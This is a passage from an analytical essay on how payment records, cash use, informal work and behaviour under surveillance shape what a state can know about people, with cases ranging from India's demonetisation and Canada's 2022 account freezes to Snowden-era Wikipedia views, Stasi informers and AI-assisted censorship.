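| Digital euro, offline (planned) | Nobody, if it works as promised | Nobody at the till, but a provider could refuse to load the device |

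The power to block a payment may lie abroad. The Brussels Times' *ECB pushes digital euro, exposing reliance on non-European payment systems* reports that two-thirds of euro area countries depend entirely on international card schemes for payments in shops. Piero Cipollone, a member of the ECB's executive board, warned that this dependence could leave Europeans cut off from those schemes. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, said that his bank cards largely stopped working, even in Europe, after the United States imposed sanctions on him in August 2025.

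### How much still goes unrecorded

Americans made about a third of their payments in cash in 2016 but only 14 percent in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's annual survey (O'Brien and Phelps 2026, *2026 Findings from the Diary of Consumer Payment Choice*). The average person made 47 payments a month, six of them in cash. Of the 30 payments made in person, about 24 left a record of roughly where the payer was, or nearly one a day.

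Cards overtook cash in euro area shops for the first time in the ECB's latest consumer survey, SPACE, with 45 percent of payments against 44 percent for cash, according to The Straits Times' *Card payments overtake cash in eurozone shops for first time*. The cash share was 18 percent in the Netherlands and 58 percent in Slovenia. IT Finanzmagazin's *Zahlungsverhalten* (2026) reports that cash made up 79 percent of shop payments in 2016. When online purchases and payments between individuals are included, the cash share fell from 68 percent in 2019 to 35 percent in 2026.

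That 35 percent isn't comparable with the American 14 percent. The European survey leaves out regular payments such as rent and subscriptions, as mobiFlip's *Historischer Wechsel* notes, while the American one includes bills. People rarely make regular payments in cash, so leaving them out raises cash's measured share.

Cash's share also looks smaller by value than by number of payments. In Germany, a central bank study found that people used cash for 45 percent of their purchases in 2025 (cash.ch, *EZB*), but these purchases made up only 23 percent of the value (osna.fm, *Germany's Payments Shift*). In the United States, five out of six cash payments were for less than $25. *2024 Survey and Diary of Consumer Payment Choice* (Foster, Greene and Stavins, 2025) puts the average consumer's total payments at $6,867 a month. Six cash payments averaging $40 each would come to $240, or about 3.5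 percent of that total.

A tax office cares mainly about the value of payments. Someone trying to reconstruct a person's movements may learn more from the number of payments, because buying a €3 coffee reveals a time and place just as buying a €300 coat does. People increasingly use cards for small purchases too. The average card payment in the euro area fell from €59 in 2019 to €35 in 2026, although people still make most payments under €20 in cash.

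The value of euro notes in circulation rose from about €1.1 trillion at the end of 2016 to about €1.6 trillion at the end of 2024, even as people used cash less in shops. People keep notes as savings, and many euro notes are outside the euro area. The ECB has estimated that people used only about a fifth of euro notes, by value, for everyday payments in 2019. The average amount of cash Americans store at home or elsewhere has also more than doubled since 2016, to $364. A growing stock of notes therefore isn't evidence of more hidden trade. It does mean some people could get by for a while without a bank, though $364 wouldn't last long.

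Cash use also varies by age and place. Americans aged 55 and over made ten cash payments a month, compared with two for those under 25. Rural residents made nine, and people in towns and suburbs made six. If young city-dwellers are more likely to organize a protest, rulers may have the most complete payment records for the people they most want to watch.

Surveys of poorer countries use cruder measures. The World Bank's Global Findex found that 79 percent of the world's adults had a financial account in 2024, and about 1.3 billion did not. In low- and middle-income countries, 42 percent of adults had paid a merchant digitally during the year, up from 35 percent in 2021. But Findex counts someone who paid digitally once the same as someone who did so every day, so it can't show how much of people's spending left a record.

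### How anyone counts informal work

The informal economy is lawful work and trade that the state does not register, tax or regulate. The International Labour Organization (ILO) estimated in 2023 that about 2 billion people, or 58 percent of the world's workers, had informal jobs. Its figures come mostly from household surveys, in which interviewers ask, for example, whether an employer pays social insurance contributions or whether a business is registered. Workers may not know the answer, and some countries rarely survey them.

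Informal work can still leave records. A cleaner whose employer pays her by bank transfer but makes no social security contributions counts as informal, yet her bank has a record of every payment. As more informal workers use phones to pay and get paid, unrecorded economic activity can shrink much faster than informal employment.

Estimates of informal output are much less certain than counts of workers. *The Long Shadow of Informality*, a 2021 World Bank book, puts informal output at about a third of GDP in developing economies. Economists can't observe this output, so they infer it from what they can observe.

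One way to estimate the size of the hidden economy is to work out how much cash people should hold, given their incomes and interest rates, and attribute the excess to hidden trade. If the excess is 20 billion and each unit of cash supports eight units of output a year, the hidden economy is worth 160 billion, but only 100 billion if each unit supports five. Nobody can observe how much output each unit supports. If people are keeping the extra cash at home, the hidden economy could be close to zero.

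Another method infers the level of informality from its assumed causes, such as taxes and unemployment, and its visible signs, such as cash use and the share of people in work. Leandro Medina and Friedrich Schneider used it in *Shadow Economies Around the World* (2018), an International Monetary Fund working paper, to estimate that informal activity averaged about 32 percent of GDP across 158 countries between 1991 and 2015. The method shows only whether informality is higher or lower than in another place or year, so they needed an outside estimate to convert the results into percentages. The econometrician Trevor Breusch has shown that such results depend heavily on arbitrary choices made in this conversion.

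Estimates by this method put Italy's shadow economy above 20 percent of GDP. The national statistical office, which compares surveys of workers and firms with official records, puts it at about 10 percent, even though it counts some illegal trade. If two methods differ by a factor of two in a country with good statistics, a change of a few percentage points in the estimate for a poorer country could easily be an error.

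### Taking cash away in India and rewarding cards in Uruguay

On the evening of 8 November 2016, India's government announced that the 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, which made up 86 percent of the currency by value, would stop being legal tender at midnight. People could deposit the notes in a bank, but the government expected that those with large untaxed hoards wouldn't dare to. Over 99 percent of the notes came back. Some hoarders probably deposited theirs through relatives or employees, so the banks' records of who deposited the money didn't always show who owned it.

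After India's demonetisation in 2016, the shortage of new notes was worse in some districts than others, largely because of how the central bank distributed them. In *Cash and the Economy* (2020), Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Gita Gopinath and colleagues find that economic activity fell further, and people took up electronic payments faster, where the shortage was worse. They estimate that the policy reduced output by at least 2 percent in the last two months of 2016, and that the effect faded over the next few months.

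*Does Going Cashless Make You Tax-Rich?* (2023), by Satadru Das, Lucie Gadenne and colleagues, used similar differences between areas to study firms' tax returns. Where the shock led to more electronic payments, firms reported more sales to the tax authority. This is good evidence that payment records can improve tax compliance, but weaker evidence for cancelling banknotes, which hurt people with nothing to hide and didn't get rid of cash. By 2025 the value of notes in circulation was about twice its level before the announcement.

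From August 2014, Uruguay reduced value-added tax, normally 22 percent, by up to 4 percentage points for customers who paid by card. In *Electronic Payment Technology and Tax Compliance*, Anne Brockmeyer and Magaly Sáenz Somarriba found that card payments rose sharply but the amount of tax that firms paid barely changed.

One reason may be that card records expose underreporting only when a shop's card sales exceed the total sales it declares. If a shop sells goods worth 100,000 pesos a month, 20,000 of them by card, and declares sales of 60,000, the tax office can't catch it by looking at card payments, even if they double to 40,000. India's shock may have pushed more firms past the point where card sales exceed declared sales. Firms can also offset higher reported sales by claiming higher costs, as firms in Ecuador did.

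The same limit applies to payment records. A card statement can prove that someone bought something, but they may also have made purchases that don't appear on it.

### Traders who went back to cash

In July 2025, tax officials in the Indian state of Karnataka sent notices to thousands of small traders. They had used data from UPI, India's instant payment system, to find unregistered traders whose receipts exceeded the sales tax threshold of 4 million rupees a year for goods. One vegetable seller received a demand for 2.9 million rupees, based on receipts of 16.3 million over four years. He protested that he sold mostly fresh vegetables, which are exempt.

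The officials had a reliable record of the payments but not of their purpose. A trader's account might also contain loans or money from relatives, and adding up the receipts would count these as sales. Some vendors put up signs saying that they took only cash. After traders threatened to strike, the chief minister promised that the state wouldn't pursue old arrears from small traders, but said those above the threshold had to register.

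News reports of the signs don't show how many vendors gave up digital payments, or for how long. A vendor whose customers carry no cash would lose sales by refusing UPI. The episode still shows that people will give up a convenient technology, at least briefly, if they think it exposes them to a bill they can't pay.

A false rumour about a tax was enough to make Brazil's government withdraw a financial reporting rule. From January 2025, the rule required payment companies, as well as banks, to report customers whose transactions exceeded 5,000 reais a month. It covered Pix, the central bank's popular instant payment system. The reports would contain monthly totals, not individual purchases. Banks already had to report customers above 2,000 reais, so the rule would have meant less reporting for some people. But false claims spread that the government was about to tax Pix, and an opposition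 politician's video about the rule reached an enormous audience. The government withdrew the rule on 15 January.

That August, police raided a network that had allegedly laundered money for organized crime through fuel companies and financial technology firms. Investigators said that one of the financial technology firms had handled 46 billion reais in four years. The next day, the tax authority required financial technology firms to follow the same reporting rules as banks. The government got much of what it had wanted within eight months, once it could present the change as a measure against organized crime.

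In Ghana, the reason to avoid digital payments was their cost more than the exposure they brought. In May 2022 the government introduced a 1.5 percent levy on electronic transfers above 100 cedis a day. Someone who sent 500 cedis paid 6 cedis, but could avoid the charge by handing over cash. The levy raised far less than the government had forecast. The government cut the rate to 1 percent in 2023, and a new government repealed the levy in 2025. A ruler who wants complete payment records therefore has reason to keep digital payments cheap, even if that means forgoing revenue.

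### Digital currencies and limits on cash

China's e-CNY is the largest central bank digital currency, but it gives the state only a small part of the country's payment records. Alipay and WeChat Pay records currently reveal more about Chinese people's spending. By the end of November 2025, people had made about 3.5 billion e-CNY payments since the pilots began. The euro area, with about a quarter of China's population, made 83.5 billion non-cash payments in the second half of 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus outpaces euro area in shift to digital payments* (2026). In January 2026 China began to let banks pay interest on e-CNY balances, which makes the currency more like an ordinary deposit and may attract more users.

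The digital euro doesn't exist yet. WAM's *European Parliament backs talks on a digital euro proposal* (2026) reports that Parliament voted by 416 to 169 on 9 July 2026 to open talks with the member states. Parliament's position would limit personal data use to what the system strictly needs, cap the amount each person can hold, and forbid businesses to ban cash. The ECB hopes to launch the currency in 2029, according to PYMNTS's *EU Parliament Gives Digital Euro Its Blessing* (2026). In a letter quoted by Payment Expert (2026), large banks objected that the design mostly duplicates private services "without offering any clear added value for consumers". The offline version could be an exception, because it promises more privacy than card payments can offer.

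A later government could change these rules. It could more easily loosen a limit on data the system already collects than recover details the offline version never recorded. The holding cap would also keep most of a person's money in a bank, where existing rules on disclosure and freezing apply.

In January 2025 President Trump issued an order prohibiting US federal agencies from creating or promoting a central bank digital currency. A later president could revoke the order, and in July 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would make the ban law. Supporters of a ban fear that the government could use such a currency to watch and control what people buy. Banks and card companies already record most purchases, however. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution doesn't protect customers' bank records from the government, because the customers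 have shared the information with the bank. Congress later added some legal protection, with many exceptions.

From July 2027 the European Union will also ban businesses from making or accepting cash payments above €10,000. Member states can set lower limits, as several already do. Private individuals can still sell each other a car for cash. Businesses covered by money-laundering rules will have to identify customers who pay €3,000 or more in cash. The €10,000 limit is aimed at laundering and hardly affects everyday purchases, so it would be more useful for detecting criminals who spend large sums than for tracking dissidents through small purchases such as train tickets.

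### Freezing accounts in Canada

In February 2022, truck drivers and other protesters blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings to oppose Covid-19 rules. The Canadian government declared an emergency and ordered banks to stop serving people who took part in the illegal blockades. Banks didn't need a court order, and the government protected them from lawsuits for complying. Police gave the banks names, and the banks searched their records for matching customers. The banks froze about 280 accounts containing roughly 8 million Canadian dollars. The emergency ended after nine days, and banks soon reopened most of the accounts.

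Freezing the accounts took little information about payments. The police already had protesters' names from the streets, so the banks mainly had to match them to customers. Nobody had to find the person to enforce the order, as with a fingerprint check at a food shop. A frozen joint account also shut out the other holder, so some of the people affected hadn't protested.

In January 2024 the Federal Court ruled that the declaration was unreasonable and that the way banks shared customers' information had violated the right against unreasonable search. An appeal court upheld the decision in January 2026. A judgment two years later would not stop someone from capturing a state if the outcome were decided in the first week.

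Freezing accounts is less certain to work against a mass movement. Freezing 280 accounts barely affects a banking system, but freezing a million would stop rent, wages and loan repayments to people who had taken no part in the movement. If the public expected a freeze on that scale, many would rush to withdraw their savings, and the ruler would have to choose between a banking crisis and a limit on everyone's withdrawals. The ruler might do better to freeze the accounts of a few hundred organizers and rely on news of it to deter everyone else.

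### What visibility offers, and whether AI can reach cash users

Many people have good reasons to want their payments on record. In *FinTech Lending and Cashless Payments*, Pulak Ghosh, Boris Vallee and Yao Zeng found that small Indian firms with more cashless payments were more likely to get a loan from an online lender and got better terms. A shopkeeper with no collateral can use the record to show a lender that customers come every day. The same record might also lead to a tax notice, so whether she accepts digital payments depends partly on whether she expects the loan or the tax notice first.

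Less cash can also mean less street crime. During the 1990s, the American state of Missouri replaced welfare cheques with payment cards in different counties at different times. *Less Cash, Less Crime* (2017), by Richard Wright, Erdal Tekin and colleagues, estimates that the change reduced overall crime by almost 10 percent, probably because there was less cash to steal. But criminals also target digital payments. In the ECB's 2026 survey, 28 percent of consumers had faced attempted payment fraud in the past year and 5 percent had lost money.

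AI can help the tax office estimate the sales of businesses that take cash, because such businesses usually buy supplies from others that keep records. A bakery that buys ten tonnes of flour a year and uses half a kilogram per loaf can bake about 20,000 loaves. If it sells 12,000 by card and declares 13,000 in total, an inspector can ask what happened to the other 7,000. Inspectors have long made such calculations by hand, for a few businesses at a time. A language model that reads invoices in any format could make them for every bakery in the country. Some bakers waste more loaves than others, so a discrepancy would justify a visit but wouldn't prove that the bakery had hidden sales.

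None of this identifies who bought the bread. An analyst would need other records to learn about a customer who pays cash. Her withdrawals show when and where she got the money, and her phone may show that she was in the shop. Other people's records can also expose her. If four friends eat together and one pays by card while the rest give him cash, his statement shows a bill large enough for four. If one of them repays him by app with the note "for the leaflets", a model can read the note. People in the euro area still make 44 percent of their payments to each other in cash, which leaves no such note.

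These inferences are much less reliable than a card payment record, and no published test seems to have measured how often AI gets them right for cash users. Their accuracy would depend heavily on how much else the person does with a phone or in writing.

Paying in cash could also become suspicious in itself, as giving up a smartphone did in Xinjiang, but this is unlikely while nearly everyone uses cash. More than four in five Americans used cash in the previous month, and people who prefer another payment method make about 70 percent of in-person cash payments. In the euro area, only 3 percent of consumers never use cash. If occasional users stopped, those left would be mostly older, poorer or rural, and a 22-year-old in a city who withdrew €200 every week would be easier to pick out.

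People who use cash occasionally depend partly on shops continuing to accept it. The ECB's *Cash remains most widely accepted payment method in euro area* (2026) reports that 92 percent of companies with physical premises accept cash. The Brussels Times' *Cash acceptance rebounds to 92% in euro area, as digital grows faster* adds that this is 2 percentage points more than in 2024. Customers, however, reported that shops accepted cash for 93 percent of their payments, down from 95 percent. A law requiring shops to take cash would help, but it can't make people carry it. The share of Americans carrying any cash fell to 76 percent in 2025, the largest drop in a single year since 2018.

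## How people and their data change under observation

Karnataka's traders went back to cash once they learned that tax officials were adding up their receipts. If people react to other kinds of surveillance the same way, a state that watches more closely may end up with worse records. Researchers have tested this mainly by studying what people did after Edward Snowden's leaks about the US National Security Agency (NSA) in June 2013. The leaks changed how much the public knew about the NSA's programmes, which had already been running for years.

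### Wikipedia and Google after June 2013

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles covered topics from a US Department of Homeland Security list of terrorism-related keywords, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. Penney fitted one straight line to the months before the June 2013 surveillance leaks and another to the months after. The gap between the lines in June 2013 measures the immediate effect on views, and the difference in their slopes measures any lasting effect.

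Total views dropped by over 30 percent, or by just under 25 percent excluding the article on Hamas, whose readership rose sharply during the wars in Gaza. These remaining views had been rising by about 41,000 a month but then began falling by about 26,000 a month. Traffic to English Wikipedia overall also dropped by about 15 percent that June, so only about 10 percentage points of the smaller drop were specific to these topics.

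Penney also compared the 30 most sensitive articles with articles about domestic security agencies, which readers had less reason to avoid. Views fell by 26 percent in the first group and 19 percent in the second. Correcting for the tendency of each month's figure to resemble the last changed these falls to 25 and 7 percent, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the method.

The study became evidence in a lawsuit that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, brought against the NSA. The Justice Department paid a statistician to examine it. Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, points out that 35 of the 48 articles had their busiest month before May 2013, and argues that the leaks can't have caused the declines in their traffic.

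This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a single news event can give an article its busiest month regardless of its later readership. The data cover 16 months before May 2013 and 15 after it. If the busiest months fell at random, about 24 articles would have peaked before May and about 22 after it. Instead, 35 peaked before and 11 after, which suggests readership was generally higher in the earlier period but doesn't show when it fell.

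Salzberg's objection about timing is better. Total views peaked in April, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, and were already falling in May. Penney's model allows for a break only in June, so it may attribute to the leaks a decline that began before them. Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, answers that the pattern is clear in the four articles that people rated most sensitive, on improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate. But people would also look up these topics after a bombing. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, replies that Penney's graphs of these articles show the decline starting in May.

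The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker still. Salzberg found that the articles had about as many views in later years, up to 2018, as in 2012 to 2014. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) notes that Penney's counts of article views left out people reading on phones. A gradual move to phones could explain some of the downward trend, but not a sudden drop.

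Google searches for sensitive terms also fell after the Snowden leaks. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker tracked 282 search terms in eleven countries through 2013. Nearly 6,000 people each rated one term by how likely it was to get them into trouble with the US government or with a friend. Searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10 percent. Searches that might cause trouble with a friend fell too, but mainly outside the United States.

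The estimate has changed between versions of the paper. Penney cites a fall of 5 percent, while *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post about an early version on the statistics blog StatsChat, describes a small decline that appeared only in the United States. Google publishes each term's popularity on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of the number of searches, so nobody outside the company can say how many searches disappeared.

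Some people probably avoided sensitive topics for a while, but the effect was modest. A fall of 10 percent leaves the state with 90 percent of the record, though the missing part may be the part it wants. Suppose that 1,000 people look up dirty bombs in a month, ten of them because they are planning an attack, and that 100 of the 1,000 then stop. If the plotters are no more cautious than anyone else, nine of them remain in the log, but if all ten are among those who stop, none do.

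### Informers in East Germany

The data in both Snowden studies end within 15 months of the leaks, and few of the people they cover had reason to expect prison for looking something up. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had nearly 190,000 informers by the late 1980s in a population of about 16 million. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) examines how this surveillance affected people after the regime ended.

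Lichter and colleagues compared areas on either side of the borders between the Stasi's administrative districts, which recruited informers at different rates. A simple comparison of places would be misleading because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented. Places with more informers had lower trust in other people and in institutions after reunification, and lower incomes. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2016), the working-paper version of the study, also reports less social activity, fewer self-employed people, higher unemployment and more people moving away. The method depends on neighbouring areas being alike in other ways, but East German districts also had their own civilian administrations, which may have differed.

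Distrust of officials may make society harder for a ruler to read, because people tell officials less. Distrust among neighbours can have the opposite effect, because people find it harder to organize and the ruler has fewer groups to find. The study measures trust and prosperity, not how well the Stasi understood the country, so it can't show which effect was larger.

### The digital dictator's dilemma

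Software that detects dissent has to be trained on examples of it. A censorship program, for example, can learn from posts that human censors have already deleted or allowed. The political scientist Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that repression makes this training data worse, because frightened people stop writing the posts from which the program would learn. He calls this the "digital dictator's dilemma". On this view, preference falsification, in which people hide their real opinions, misleads the ruler and also makes the ruler's software less accurate.

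Yang tested the idea in an experiment with censorship data from China. The more censorship and repression there had already been, the less accurately AI picked out posts to censor. Its accuracy fell further in times of crisis, when people reveal what they really think. More data didn't easily solve the problem, but data from freer societies helped.

More data may not be enough. Suppose people used to mock a leader with 100 nicknames, but after a crackdown only five still appear online. Collecting ten times as many posts would just produce more examples of the same five. If a bank then fails and angry people start using the other 95, a program trained on these posts won't recognize those nicknames.

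Yang's finding about freer societies suggests that large language models weaken the dilemma. Their developers train them on text from many countries, so a police force that runs one may benefit from criticism that people wrote where it was safe. The model might recognize a joke about the leader as dissent even if nobody in the country had dared to post one before. But it can't detect opinions that people have stopped expressing.

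Opinions are also easier to withhold than many other kinds of information. Someone can stop complaining about the government without much disruption to her life, but she still has to go to work, pay her rent and phone her mother. Records of location, payments and contacts should therefore lose less of their value under repression than posts do, though Yang's test doesn't cover such records. They may also show that people met without showing why.

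### Machine-made text, accounts and transactions

Records also become harder to interpret when machines produce more of them. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), Weixin Liang and colleagues estimate that by late 2024 about 18 percent of the text in a sample of American consumers' financial complaints was written by or with the help of a language model, as was up to 24 percent of the text in corporate press releases. Such a complaint still explains what the bank did, but its wording reveals less about the customer. A similar loss may explain why models could rarely identify the reviewer behind an AI-written peer review.

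Opinion polls are more vulnerable to manipulation because someone can invent the respondents as well as their answers. For a 2025 article in *PNAS*, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8 percent of the standard checks for inattentive people and bots. He calculated that between 10 and 52 false responses would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election. A ruler who relies on anonymous online polls could easily be misled about his own popularity.

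Automated activity was distorting data about people before language models existed. Marthews and Tucker note that daily users of Tor, a network that conceals where internet traffic comes from, rose from under one million to over five million in the summer and autumn of 2013. Tor's developers traced most of the increase to a botnet, a network of infected computers whose owners didn't know what the machines were doing. Without that finding, the increase would look like a huge reaction to Snowden.

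Fake online accounts are cheap to open, though a state can make them more expensive. An index published by Cambridge University researchers in December 2025 tracks the price of the phone verification they require. The price averaged about 26 US cents in the United States and nearly $5 in Japan, which has strict identity rules for SIM cards. Such rules reduce false data by making ordinary phone users more legible to the state.

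False identities get into official records too. In June 2025, the US Justice Department said a North Korean scheme had used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get remote jobs at over 100 companies. A tax office that looked up those employees would find real people who had never done the work.

Programs that detect AI-written text have improved along with the models that write it. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that the best commercial detector made almost no mistakes on medium-length and long passages. But as in the search for plotters, even a very accurate detector would wrongly flag many letters written by people if it checked a whole country's post. The police also can't use it to determine whether the sender means what the letter says, because a real dissident may use a chatbot to improve her grammar.

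Trade between AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, could add records that no person has read. If a household's agent asks 40 shops' agents for the price of a washing machine and buys from one, it creates 40 conversations and one payment. The conversations may all be stored, in which case the difficulty is reading them. Another model could do that unless the agents used a code. There seems to be no reliable public count of such trade.

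AI agents might make purchases easier to trace. Someone has to pay when an agent buys the wrong thing, so the companies involved want proof of what the customer asked for. A payment protocol Google announced in September 2025 uses signed records of the user's instructions and of the goods in the basket. A bank that received those records would learn much more than it does from a card payment.

### Encryption as a limit on recording

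Noise makes records harder to read, but end-to-end encryption can keep message content out of them altogether. The company that carries a message has no readable copy to hand over, and a better language model doesn't change that.

Most people who use end-to-end encryption never chose it. Marthews and Tucker report that at the end of 2013, after months of publicity about surveillance, the privacy-focused search engine DuckDuckGo had only 0.4 percent as much traffic as Google. WhatsApp, by contrast, turned on end-to-end encryption for everyone in 2016 and had more than three billion users by 2025. A few companies' default settings therefore protect far more conversations than individual caution does.

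Governments can pressure those companies. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering British users its optional end-to-end encryption for cloud backups, after reports that the government had secretly ordered it to provide access. Russia restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram that August, and from September it required sellers to install a state-backed messaging app, Max, on new phones. By contrast, in November 2025 the European Union's member states agreed a negotiating position on child abuse material that left out compulsory scanning of messages.

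Police have a serious case for access, because encryption protects people who share such material as well as dissidents. But outsiders can also exploit a system that gives police access, without taking over any of the government. In 2024 the US government said that hackers linked to China had broken into American phone companies and copied some of the information that police had requested under court orders. Federal officials then advised people at high risk, such as senior politicians, to use end-to-end encrypted apps.

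Even when messages are encrypted, the messaging company may still know who contacted whom and when, and the phone carrier knows roughly where each phone was. AI assistants may also create readable copies of the messages. If someone asks an assistant that runs on a company's servers to summarize her encrypted chats, that company receives text that the messaging service cannot read.

### Hiding, complying and adding noise

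People who know they are being watched may hide what they do or stop doing it. The records often look the same in both cases, though the difference may determine whether a ruler keeps power. Penney's page counts, for example, can't show whether readers lost interest in dirty bombs or read about them elsewhere.

Suppose 1,000 people attend an opposition group's meetings and all of them appear in the police's records. The government then announces a new surveillance system, and the number on record falls to 100.

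| | Mostly compliance | Mostly hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Attend and appear in the records | 100 | 100 |
| Attend without appearing | 100 | 700 |
| Stay at home | 800 | 200 |
| Real attendance | 200 | 800 |

The police see the same 100 names in both cases, but the group is four times as large in the second. If false accounts or mistaken matches added 400 innocent people to the list, four out of five of its 500 names would be wrong.

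Hiding and noise both reduce legibility, as flight to the hills once did. Compliance also removes information, since the police no longer learn who would attend a gathering if it were safe, but it gives the ruler much of what he wanted the information for. Compliance depends more on what people believe about the system than on how well it works, as when Dutch Jews registered in 1941.

A captor might benefit from such beliefs before his staff learned to use the software he had taken over. But these beliefs can change faster than the records do. In Leipzig in the autumn of 1989, the Stasi still had its files and informers, yet the Monday demonstrations grew from a few thousand people to around 70,000 on 9 October. The security forces let them march, and the crowds grew larger in the following weeks.
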